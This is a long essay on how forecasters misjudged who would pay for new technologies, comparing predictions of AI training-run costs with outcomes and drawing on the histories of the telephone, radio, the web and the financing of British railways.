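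Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed more about growth. Cotra forecast that spending would double every two and a half years after 2025. The superforecasters' medians implied that it would double every 8.4 years, growing from $35 million in 2024 to only about $300 million in 2050.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slower growth in spending accounted for a large part of the delay, more than any of their other answers. The superforecasters did not accept the model, however, and thought transformative AI much less likely than this result implies.

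### What the runs cost

Epoch AI has since estimated the cost of individual training runs, in 2023 dollars. Each estimate covers energy and the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses up, so it is far lower than the price of the computers the run needs. Epoch AI puts the cost at $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero, $2 million for GPT-3 and $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The highest estimate is $500 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

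Two other forecasts can be compared with these numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, written in early 2023, estimated that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

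| Forecaster | Amount | Date | Costliest run on the list by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $80 million | end of 2021 | $4 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million | end of 2024 | $50 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | close to $1 billion | 2024 | $50 million |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | $380 million | 2025 | $500 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 2025 | $500 million |

Cotra forecast spending well for 2025 but badly for earlier years. She thought an $80 million training run was quite likely by the end of 2021, which is twenty times the cost of the most expensive run on the list. Her billion-dollar figure for 2025 was too high by a factor of two, or slightly more after inflation. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she revised it in the right direction, saying that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

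The superforecasters appear to have done better than Cotra, but comparing their $35 million with the list's $50 million overstates their accuracy. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament, and that run had already cost more than they expected anyone to spend on one by the end of 2024. They could not have known this, because OpenAI had not announced the run. The list also probably leaves out the largest run of 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5, which came out early in 2025. If even half of that went to GPT-4.5, the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of seven.

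Their growth rate was much less accurate. It implies about $38 million for 2025, a thirteenth of what Grok 4 cost. Grok 4 also cost more than the figure they had implied for 2050.

As for Carey's ceiling, OpenAI trained GPT-4 around the time a training run on the old trend would have cost $20 billion, and GPT-4 cost one five-hundredth of that. His starting point was too high, which explains part of the difference, but the trend also ended long before any company reached the limit of what it could afford.

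Spending since Grok 4 is harder to track because the leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the same data to July 2026, shows none that cost more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used about twice as much computing power as Grok 4. That would cost $1 billion at Grok 4's price per operation, or perhaps $700 million if chips improved at their recent rate. By that estimate, the billion-dollar run Cotra forecast is arriving about a year or two late.

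In 2026, the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and also judged her "pretty close" on willingness to spend. But she underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers learn to get more out of the same computing power. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was around 200%. Her central date for transformative AI, which the blog puts in the 2050s, now looks much too late.

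### One run is a small part of the bill

These figures understate the cost of AI because they cover only the final training run, which is the last step in building a model. Before that, a company pays for smaller experiments, artificial training data, and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's computing bill for research and development at $5 billion in 2024. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of that, compared with about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Serving customers is an additional cost.

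Total AI spending has grown enormously. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as roughly a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front.

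No company has come near spending Carey's $20 billion on a single experiment, but one company's computing budget for a single year is two and a half times that amount. Carey based the $20 billion on the entire research budgets of Amazon and Google. It was far too low as an estimate of what a private company could spend on AI. A forecaster who perfectly predicted only the cost of the largest run would still not have known how much money the industry was going to need.

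### The government project that has not happened

Most of these ceilings were based on public programmes. Carey and Cotra both used the Manhattan Project and Apollo, although Cotra expected companies to pay. Lohn and Musser used a laser laboratory and a particle search. No private scientific project on that scale existed for comparison. Other writers went further and expected governments to be in charge.

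In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom left open how large the winning project would be. He thought that copying a human brain into software would take a large, well-funded programme, but that a small team might conceivably build a superintelligent machine by finding the right algorithm. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to success, for national security reasons, but was less sure that they would notice in time.

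In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected companies to pay for the next few years of growth out of AI product revenue. He sketched total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and a single $1 trillion computer cluster by 2030. But he did not believe that a start-up could be left to handle superintelligence, and he expected the US government to start its own project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. He compared the companies' likely role to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build weapons for the Department of Defense.

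Aschenbrenner's spending forecast for 2026 was too low, although his readers thought his figures were wild. Capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. His forecast of a government project can't be judged yet because the date he gave for it hasn't arrived. As of December 2026, private companies still develop the leading American models and raise the money for them.

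One reason to expect a government to pay for an AI project is that nobody else can afford to, as with Apollo. That reason mostly disappears if companies can raise close to a trillion dollars a year themselves. Bostrom's reason was security, which doesn't depend on who can afford the project. A government could act on it by regulating or taking over a company that investors had already funded.

### A billion dollars in pledges

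OpenAI first relied on donors, the payers radio's idealists had hoped for. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

The size of the pledge had more to do with appearances than with a budget. In November 2015, according to emails OpenAI later published during a legal dispute with him, Musk argued for announcing much more than $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from other donors.

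By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. They thought a non-profit could not raise that much. Early in 2018 Musk endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and use Tesla's profits to fund its work. OpenAI's other leaders did not agree, and he left the board. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

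In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take money from investors. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Moravec's offhand guess of 1998 had proved largely right, although Microsoft was paying for another organisation's researchers as well as its own.

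Musk's estimate of billions of dollars a year was much more accurate than the estimate behind the 2015 announcement, and more accurate than the superforecasters' view four years later of how fast costs would grow. He had the advantage of seeing a leading laboratory's plans from the inside. But he wrongly concluded that OpenAI had almost no chance without Tesla, because he did not foresee how much outside investors would provide.

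Donors funded OpenAI while it had nothing to sell, as ARPA had done for computer networks. But OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is fifty times the total donors pledged in 2015, and several hundred times what they actually gave.

### The customers come last

Hardly any of these early forecasts started with customers. Cotra expected companies to spend hundreds of millions on experiments that brought in little revenue. Carey mentioned large economic gains from AI only as an extreme case that might let the trend continue past its limits. OpenAI's investors in 2019 had no customer forecast either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that May that the company had no idea how it might earn revenue. He said he had informally promised investors that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make them a return. Some of the superforecasters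 in 2022 did argue that spending would rise as AI created more value, but they were explaining why the median might be too low.

Doubts about customers later became a common argument against the AI build-out. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron said that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow, and he called Meta a dying company. If he had been right, the advertisers and businesses that funded much of the investment would have been leaving. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, compared his claims with the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and that of Google's parent company rose by 15% and then 23%. Meta's operating profit grew by only 10% in that half-year because its costs rose faster than its revenue.

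Useful forecasts of AI developers' revenue are recent, because the developers had little revenue to extrapolate from until about 2023. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had grown tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion, and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Epoch AI called extending these trends aggressive, because such growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. Both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026 than the trends implied.

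Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. That total is approximate, partly because companies differ in how they count sales made through partners, but the superforecasters' date was at least five months too late. An earlier group made a much larger error on training costs. A single training run in 2025 cost more than their forecasts had implied for 2050.

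Across the questions Todd examined, which were mostly about AI capabilities, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by taking what the company heads expected within six months and allowing six to eighteen months for it. Amodei's prediction of a billion-dollar training run in 2024 fits this rule only loosely, since the most expensive run Epoch AI could find by mid-2025 had cost half as much.

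## Why do forecasters get the payer wrong?

Moravec expected no buyer for a human-like machine until it cost about $1,000. Hoover saw no practical way to charge radio listeners. The superforecasters of 2022 thought a $300 million training run was decades away. Five explanations cover most of these errors, though each fits some cases well and fails on others. Forecasters settle too early on what a technology is for. They borrow a spending limit from an earlier project. They assume the ways of raising and collecting money won't change. They expect people to pay for entertainment and information when people would rather pay to talk to each other. And they look at a project's revenue, while investors look at a small chance of an enormous return.

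### One machine, one use

When forecasters decide what a machine is for, they usually also decide who will buy it. Moravec saw the machine as a substitute for one employee, so he expected the buyer to be an employer.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gives many older examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump, so mine owners seemed the obvious customers. Patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business, though lasers now send calls down optical fibre. Howard Aiken, who pioneered computing at Harvard, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing, but the same kind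 of machine came to do both.

Some of these mistakes came from misjudging cost rather than from a lack of imagination. American firms first thought of the video recorder as equipment for television stations, but households became the big market. Some American developers had seen the home market too, and Rosenberg thinks the Japanese makers won it because they were confident they could make the machine cheaply enough. He also partly defends Thomas Watson of IBM, who saw little market for computers in the late 1940s, because the first electronic computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, and few customers would ever have wanted that machine.

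Sarnoff is harder to explain this way. Rosenberg presents him as having the imagination that radio's inventor lacked, and he did foresee music in every home. But he wrongly expected sales of receivers to pay for it.

### Ceilings borrowed from other projects

Carey based his limits on company research budgets and Apollo, and participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned similarly. Hadshar collects their written reasons in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. People with low estimates mostly started from the cost of AI projects at the time and applied a modest multiplier. People with high estimates started from technology companies' budgets, the value AI had already shown, or the share of national output that past megaprojects had taken. One team extended the old trend to $200 billion in 2023–24 and pointed out that this exceeded the total budget of even the biggest companies.

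The tournament's experts, most of whom worked on AI or catastrophic risks, gave a median forecast of $60 million for the largest run by the end of 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $35 million. But even the experts' high-end forecasts implied that spending would grow by less than 20% a year until 2050.

A precedent like Apollo shows how much a legislature was once willing to spend on a project that would never earn anything. It is little help in predicting spending on a project with customers, whose payments increase the next year's budget and attract outside money. A company's research budget isn't a firm limit either, since managers chose that amount for the projects they had that year.

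But borrowed spending ceilings can't explain Aschenbrenner's error, because his spending forecast for 2026 was far above any company's research budget and was still too low. Also, no single training run has exceeded Carey's ceiling so far.

### New ways to pay, and old ones

In late 1876 Gardiner Hubbard, Alexander Graham Bell's main backer, offered a railway lawyer named Chauncey Depew a one-sixth share in the telephone for $10,000. Depew turned him down. (Wondermark's *True Stuff* retells the story from Depew's memoirs.) Anyone watching Hubbard look for a rich investor might have concluded that nobody would pay for the telephone.

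The company that Bell's backers formed in 1877 got around the problem by giving local firms the right to use the patents in their own territory in return for half of their shares, according to *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002). Local investors therefore paid for much of the wire. Similarly, railway contractors in Victorian Britain built lines and accepted the railway's own shares as payment. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is a similar arrangement. A forecaster who counts only the money available through existing channels will miss deals like these.

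Many of Hoover's contemporaries expected too much novelty in how radio would be funded, such as coin-operated receivers or a tax on vacuum tubes. Advertisers ended up paying for it, and they had already been supporting newspapers for generations. Hoover did not foresee a network of stations selling its evening airtime to sponsors.

Something similar happened with the web. In June 2001 the network engineer Geoff Huston (2001) wrote in *Where is the Content Economy?* that predicting a stable economic model for online content was one of the more challenging tasks. GoTo and Google were already selling search advertisements, which would go on to pay for a large part of the web, but nobody could yet see how big that business would get.

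### Films, phone calls and gossip

Around 2000, many telecom executives believed that revenue from films, music and news would pay for the internet. Leo Hindery, who had recently run Global Crossing, said he did not want to own anyone's "dumb pipes". In his 2001 essay *Content is Not King*, Andrew Odlyzko argued that the money was in the pipes. Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which sold connections, but he was attacking a strategy that the carriers themselves were pursuing.

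He used US revenue figures for 1997:

| Industry | Revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Telephone | 256.1 |
| Advertising | 187.5 |
| Motion pictures | 63.0 |
| Postal service | 58.3 |
| Radio broadcasting | 13.5 |

Odlyzko dismissed the idea that advertising could fund a network as large as the phone system, because Americans spent more on telephone service than advertisers spent in total. Content compares even less favorably with telephone service than the figures in the table show, because a film studio has to pay its actors before it can pay for delivery, while telephone customers supply their own conversation.

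He found the same pattern over two centuries. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of the US mail but brought in no more than 15% of the revenue, and letters brought in the rest. In Budapest, a service that broadcast news and entertainment by telephone cost 18 forints a year, while an ordinary phone line cost 150. One of the planners of ARPA's network wrote in 1967 that messages between users were not an important reason to build it, but e-mail became its most valued use. British mobile users sent 159 million text messages in the second quarter of 1999 and 1.42 billion a year later, while a service for reading web content on phones disappointed its backers.

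Telephone companies were slow to learn that customers wanted to use the telephone to socialize. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a manager who surveyed calls in 1909 found that 30% were "idle gossip", and disapproved. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) concludes that promoters copied the telephone's purpose from the telegraph, and that customers made it a social tool despite them.

This argument has two weak points. Households spent $133.5 billion on content in 1997 and only $85.4 billion on phone service, and businesses supplied about two-thirds of telephone revenue. Connection therefore earned more than content, but most of that revenue did not come from gossip. Radio is also a clear exception, as Odlyzko admits. It began as a way to send private messages and made its money from broadcasting, although by 1997 mobile phones earned more than twice as much from the airwaves as radio stations.

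Odlyzko's forecasts had mixed results. He wrongly expected third-generation mobile networks to be used mainly for voice calls, and he wrongly thought people would download films and music to play later instead of streaming them. PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026) puts worldwide spending on internet access at $1.3 trillion in 2025. Advertising passed $1 trillion, of which $755.6 billion was online. Access is still larger, as Odlyzko would have predicted, but PwC expects advertising to grow more than twice as fast.

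Odlyzko allowed that advertising could "help fund some services", and it now funds some of the largest companies in the world. People use social networks to talk to each other, which fits his view of what people value, but advertisers pay for the service.

### A small chance of a very large return

Investors sometimes pay for things that have no revenue and will probably fail. The reasoning fits in one line. Invest if

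p × V × s > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the total value the project would create, s is the share of that value the investor keeps, and C is the cost.

Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 5% chance of creating $10 trillion of value. If the investor keeps 30% of that value, the expected return is 0.05 × $10 trillion × 0.3, or $150 billion, which exceeds the cost. If the investor keeps only 10%, the expected return is $50 billion, which doesn't. The investor needs to keep at least 20% to break even. Someone who judges the project by its present revenue sees a $100 billion cost and no income, whatever share the investor would keep.

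OpenAI's funding in 2019 fits this well. If its first investors could expect either nothing or the maximum return of 100 times their money, any chance above 1% of getting the maximum made the investment worthwhile on average. Some of the 2022 forecasters looked at profits instead. They saw little to gain from spending more on training and suggested that companies would soon reach the same conclusion.

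Depew reckoned in his memoirs that the $10,000 he refused to invest would have become at least $100 million, ten thousand times as much. Even if he had required a return of 8% a year over the 48 years, a one-in-250 chance of that outcome would have justified the investment. Before refusing, he had asked for advice from William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union. Orton told him that Bell could never make the telephone commercial, a claim about p, and that if Bell did, Western Union held a rival patent and would take the business away from Bell, a claim about s.

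Judging projects by their present revenue doesn't explain Cotra's error. She did not judge them that way, and her figure for 2021 was still far too high.

The inequality also leaves a lot out:

- Timing. An expected $150 billion that arrives in ten years is worth about $58 billion today to an investor who wants 10% a year, so the project that passed now fails. Spending in stages works the other way. Suppose the first $10 billion reveals whether the project is hopeless, which is 80% likely, or has a 25% chance of success. The overall chance is still 5%. But the investor can stop early, and even with a 10% share comes out $22 billion ahead on average.
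- Risk. The investor loses everything 19 times out of 20. A large fund can live with that on a small stake, but a company that has bet its future cannot. Lenders can hardly take part at all, since a loan that depended on this one project would have to pay back twenty times its value just to break even. They need collateral, or a borrower with other income.
- Rivalry. If several developers succeed, competition hands more of the value to customers and s falls. But a company may also invest in a project that fails the test because staying out would cost more. Losing $50 billion on average is better than losing an existing business worth $80 billion.
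- Resale. Someone who plans to sell next year doesn't need to believe in p or V. A later buyer who will pay more is enough.

The estimates are also uncertain. With a 30% share, a 5% chance of success passes comfortably and a 3% chance fails. Nobody can reliably tell 3% from 5% for something that has never happened, so two sensible investors can reach opposite decisions. A forecaster then has to guess which of them has the money.

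### When investors expect too many customers

The opposite mistake is at least as common. Concorde flew superbly, but by Rosenberg's account it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars because too few people would pay for the speed. Communication satellites had customers, but their prospects shrank in the 1980s when optical fibre offered a better alternative. Odlyzko, writing during the telecom bust, thought the returns Wall Street expected were "almost surely ludicrously overoptimistic". He saw the same pattern in the early telegraph and telephone, where most companies failed although the industry as a whole did well.

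Investors can overestimate demand even when the average opinion is correct, because they disagree about how many customers will come and the most hopeful tend to put up the money. Rivals also count the same customers. If five companies each build for 30% of a market, together they build one and a half times what it needs, though each plan looks reasonable alone. Sometimes everyone relies on the same bad number, as when many carriers relied on false claims about how fast internet traffic was growing.

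The people who underestimated AI spending were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament's early questions. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They had expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million. The subject experts were further off on both.

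### How much of this is hindsight?

Forecasters may not have been as bad as they look, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, even if it hadn't. People also remembered their own predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union as closer to events than they had been, according to a review by Blank and colleagues.

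Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. But the sceptic's argument doesn't depend on a strong psychological effect, because selective storytelling is misleading enough by itself.

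The best example is Western Union, which in the popular account turned down Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. That figure comes from Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, who recalled it almost forty years later. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) calls the refusal "the worst decision in American business history". Wondermark, drawing on research by the historian Phil Lapsley, shows that a much-quoted internal memo dismissing the idea of a telephone in every city as idiotic is a fabrication that first appeared in print in 1968.

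Hochfelder checked the archives and found that Hubbard's letters suggest about a year of negotiations with Western Union from October 1876, but the company's own letterbooks mention no talks before 1878. In January 1878 Hubbard himself doubted that anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patent. Western Union's managers, meanwhile, had seen that the telephone might be worth something. They had bought competing patents and hired Thomas Edison to design the company's own telephone, but they had chosen the wrong patents, and Western Union left the business in an 1879 settlement with Bell.

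Rosenberg repeats the $100,000 refusal as fact. He also concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose the most important innovations of the twentieth century. That choice matters more than one doubtful story, because it leaves out the failures. By his own account most attempts at innovation fail, so a forecaster who always answered "nobody will pay for this" would usually be right, yet would be wrong about every innovation on his list.

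Forecasts such as the superforecasters' growth rate and Carey's $20 billion were written down with a number and a date, so their errors can't be blamed on hindsight. Hindsight is a stronger objection to the five explanations, because with that many to choose from, one will fit almost any mistake after the fact.

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how well people predict events ten or more years ahead and learned very little. He found that both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting mostly swap anecdotes. The forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. Researchers usually had no simple method to compare them with, and forecasters often had no clear reward for being right. In one of the better attempts, described by Open Philanthropy (2017), Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge all 100 technology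 predictions in the 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Those predictions were about which technologies would exist, not who would pay for them.

A fair test of payer forecasts would have to collect them before anyone knows who will pay, and include technologies that later fail. The forecasts would need to be specific enough to score, such as "advertising will supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue in 2030" rather than "advertisers will pay for AI." Each forecaster would give a probability, and the scoring rule would reward them for reporting what they actually believe. The baseline could be that current payers will keep paying and that spending will keep growing at the rate of the past five years. Experts' reasons matter little if their forecasts are no more accurate than this baseline.

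Testing the five explanations would also require an experiment. To test whether precedents hold forecasts down, for instance, researchers could show the cost of Apollo to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters, ask all of them to predict the most any company will spend on AI in a given year, and later compare both groups' forecasts with the actual figure.

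## What happened to the people who paid for the railways?

British investors paid for most of their country's railways in three bursts of enthusiasm, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. They did well from the first and badly from the second, and many of them did not understand what they were buying in the third. Andrew Odlyzko, who wrote *Content is Not King*, has studied all three. Few other historians have looked closely at the finances of the first or the last, so the evidence for those two depends heavily on his work.

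Private individuals supplied practically all the capital for Britain's railways. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) notes that governments everywhere else, including the United States, were heavily involved in financing the lines. British railway companies needed Parliament mainly for the legal power to make landowners sell.

| Mania | Money spent | Miles of railway open | Result for investors |
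|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | £70–80 million | 2,240 in 1844 | Good dividends by the mid-1840s |
| 1840s | about £160 million | 6,890 in 1851 | Shares fell 64% from 1845 to 1849 |
| 1860s | £170–200 million | 10,433 in 1860, 15,537 in 1870 | Heavy losses on many new lines |

### The 1830s: half a dozen bad years, then a profit

When the first mania began, the case for long-distance passenger railways rested largely on the results of one 30-mile line. Investors paid a small deposit on each share and then had to pay further instalments, known as "calls", as the work went on. The excitement of 1835–36 soon faded, but the calls continued through several years of depression and financial panic.

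*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the railways paid even though most lines cost about twice as much as planned, because the forecasts of demand were remarkably accurate and the promised profits had left plenty of room for disappointment. Sceptics had good arguments. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to suppose that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could pay, the economist J. R. McCulloch doubted that half the projects would earn a decent dividend for a long time, and others correctly said that the engineers' estimates were too low. Six lines expected to cost £5.7 million cost £11.6 million, but their combined profit in 1843 was only 11% below plan. They earned 4.5% on the money instead of the promised 10.3%, at a time when government bonds paid about 3%.

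The London and Southampton, one of the two lines in Mill's example, did better than most. By June 1835 an investor had paid £10 on a £50 share that the market valued at £5.50. By the end of 1843, someone who had paid every call and taken up every offer of new shares had put in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. A year later, annual dividends came to nearly 10% of that investment.

By January 1840, investors in a large group of leading railways, excluding the three best lines, had paid in £18.0 million for shares then worth £14.9 million. Some shareholders could not wait, and paid other people to take their shares so that they could escape further calls for capital. The people who took those shares made much of the profit.

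Odlyzko judges the first mania by its results as of the mid-1840s, which makes it look better than it did a few years later. The established lines joined the next expansion by building branches and buying other companies, and their profits fell with everyone else's. An investor who held on from 1835 had done well by 1845, but by the end of 1849 railway shares were at their lowest price of the decade.

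### The 1840s: a national network at the shareholders' expense

Between 1844 and 1846 Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway, more than three times what was already open. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of £50 million. Companies built only about half of the mileage approved during the railway mania, but the network still tripled.

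Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, uses an index of railway shares that stood at 167.9 in summer 1845 and had dropped to 60.5 by the close of 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who had invested most of a small inheritance, saw her £50 shares rise to £120 and then fall to £20. The figures per mile show what went wrong:

| Year | Miles open | Construction cost per mile | Annual revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
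| 1844 | 2,240 | £35,700 | £3,280 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £31,800 | £3,300 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £34,200 | £2,560 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £35,200 | £2,080 |

These averages include the old lines, which kept their traffic. Promoters had told investors that the new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. They cost 50% to 100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the promoters' figures implied a 6% return, and many investors hoped for more. With the same share going to running costs, a line that cost £35,000 a mile and brought in £1,250 returned about 2%.

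The East Anglian Railway was an extreme case. Its promoters told Parliament it would cost £8,786 a mile and earn £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile, and as late as 1855 it was earning only £687 a mile. In 1862 it became part of the Great Eastern, which ran trains on it for decades.

### What a sceptic could have worked out

From the 1830s Parliament required its committees to report whether each proposed line would cover its upkeep and still leave a profit. Specialists known as traffic takers made the estimates by counting the stage-coach passengers already travelling a route and assuming that a railway would carry twice as many. The method contained several errors that happened to cancel out in the 1830s, but it failed in the 1840s, when traffic takers for neighbouring lines counted the same travellers. Committees often asked them whether they had allowed for rival proposals,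 and they usually said no. Parliament, overwhelmed with applications, dropped the requirement in 1846.

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have shown that the revenue forecasts were too high. A well-known book put stage-coach travel at about 358 million passenger-miles a year in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million a year in fares nationwide. Adding freight in its 1845 proportion to fares brings the total to about £9 million. But the forecasts for the approved lines implied at least £24 million a year by about 1850, and investors who wanted 10% dividends needed revenue of £30 million to £60 million.

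Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so this calculation was also far off, because it left out economic growth. An investor who made it would still have seen that the only tested forecasting method could not support the plans. Nobody is known to have made it in quite this form at the time. The science writer Dionysius Lardner came closest, in October 1846. He calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to return even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He devoted about 200 words of a 25,000-word article to this, then said he had no room to pursue it.

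The most powerful critics, including *The Times*, *The Economist* and the rich merchant James Morrison, warned instead that building so fast would drain capital from the rest of the economy. None of them denied that the finished lines would be profitable, and Morrison feared that, as monopolies, they would be too profitable. An investor could easily have taken this as encouragement. Morrison also predicted in 1846 that railway profits might reach £28 million a year in 20 or 30 years. They did so in 1875, but the investors of 1846 were counting on profits on that scale within about five years.

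Many people blamed the losses on fraud, especially after George Hudson, the "Railway King", was exposed in 1849 for falsifying accounts and stealing from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the losses for a while but did not cause them. Honest, well-run companies suffered too, and construction costs stayed high after professional accountants began checking the books.

### The 1860s: railways without willing shareholders

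By 1860 nearly every town without a railway wanted one, but hardly anyone would buy ordinary railway shares. These had paid an average of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024). Investors did like railway bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend. But Parliament generally limited loans to a quarter of a company's capital, so that ordinary shares would absorb any losses. Promoters therefore had to find a way to finance railways without willing buyers for ordinary shares.

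Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, explains how they did it. A typical scheme went roughly like this:

1. A few landowners and lawyers put up a couple of thousand pounds, hired an engineer to plan a line, and took the plan to Parliament.
2. They borrowed the deposit that Parliament required, which was 8% of the share capital. Until 1858 they would also have needed signed commitments for three-quarters of the shares.
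3. If Parliament approved the line, they tried to sell it to an established railway at one end or the other. Each had reason to buy, since the new line could help its rival take its traffic.
4. If no railway bought it yet, a contractor agreed to build the line and took payment in the new company's own shares and bonds.
5. The contractor borrowed cash against these securities from a bank or finance house, for less than their face value, and charged the railway a high price to cover the difference.
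6. When the money ran out with the line half built, the company asked Parliament for permission to issue more preference shares and debt. The bank, which had already lent too much to walk away, lent again.

Two lawyers made it much easier for railways to borrow. In 1861 Robert Baxter persuaded parliamentary clerks that a bank or insurance company could pay the deposit in its own name, which removed most of the lender's risk. MPs found out by accident three years later. At about the same time John Horatio Lloyd got round an 1844 law against unsecured railway loans. His "Lloyd's bond" was a promise to pay for specific goods or services, so it did not legally count as a loan. The courts accepted it, and some railways then pretended to buy goods when they were borrowing cash.

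The discounts did lasting damage. Suppose a line costs £100,000 to build and its securities sell for 60% of their face value. The contractor then needs about £167,000 of securities to cover the work, and the railway has to earn a return on two-thirds more capital than the line cost to build. Much of the difference went to the middlemen who found buyers for the securities, so contractors did not keep all of it.

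Established railways, and therefore their shareholders, often ended up paying for new lines they had opposed. In March 1866 the chairman of the Great Western told shareholders that the company had too often "bought off opposition by taking over contractors' lines".

Railway companies raised about £170 million during the mania, close to 20% of a year's GDP, and spent most of it in about four years. Odlyzko later put the cost nearer £200 million. In the official figures, ordinary shares supplied only about 27% of the new capital that railways raised between 1860 and 1865. Preference shares supplied more than half, and people who bought them as the safe part of a railway were buying something much riskier.

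### Two crashes, and the experts who missed them

Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, collapsed in May 1866 after asking the Bank of England for help. Flandreau and Ugolini report in *The Crisis of 1866* that the Bank refused because the bills the firm offered as security did not meet the usual standards. The Bank then lent freely to the rest of the market, and the government relaxed the legal limit on how many banknotes the Bank could issue.

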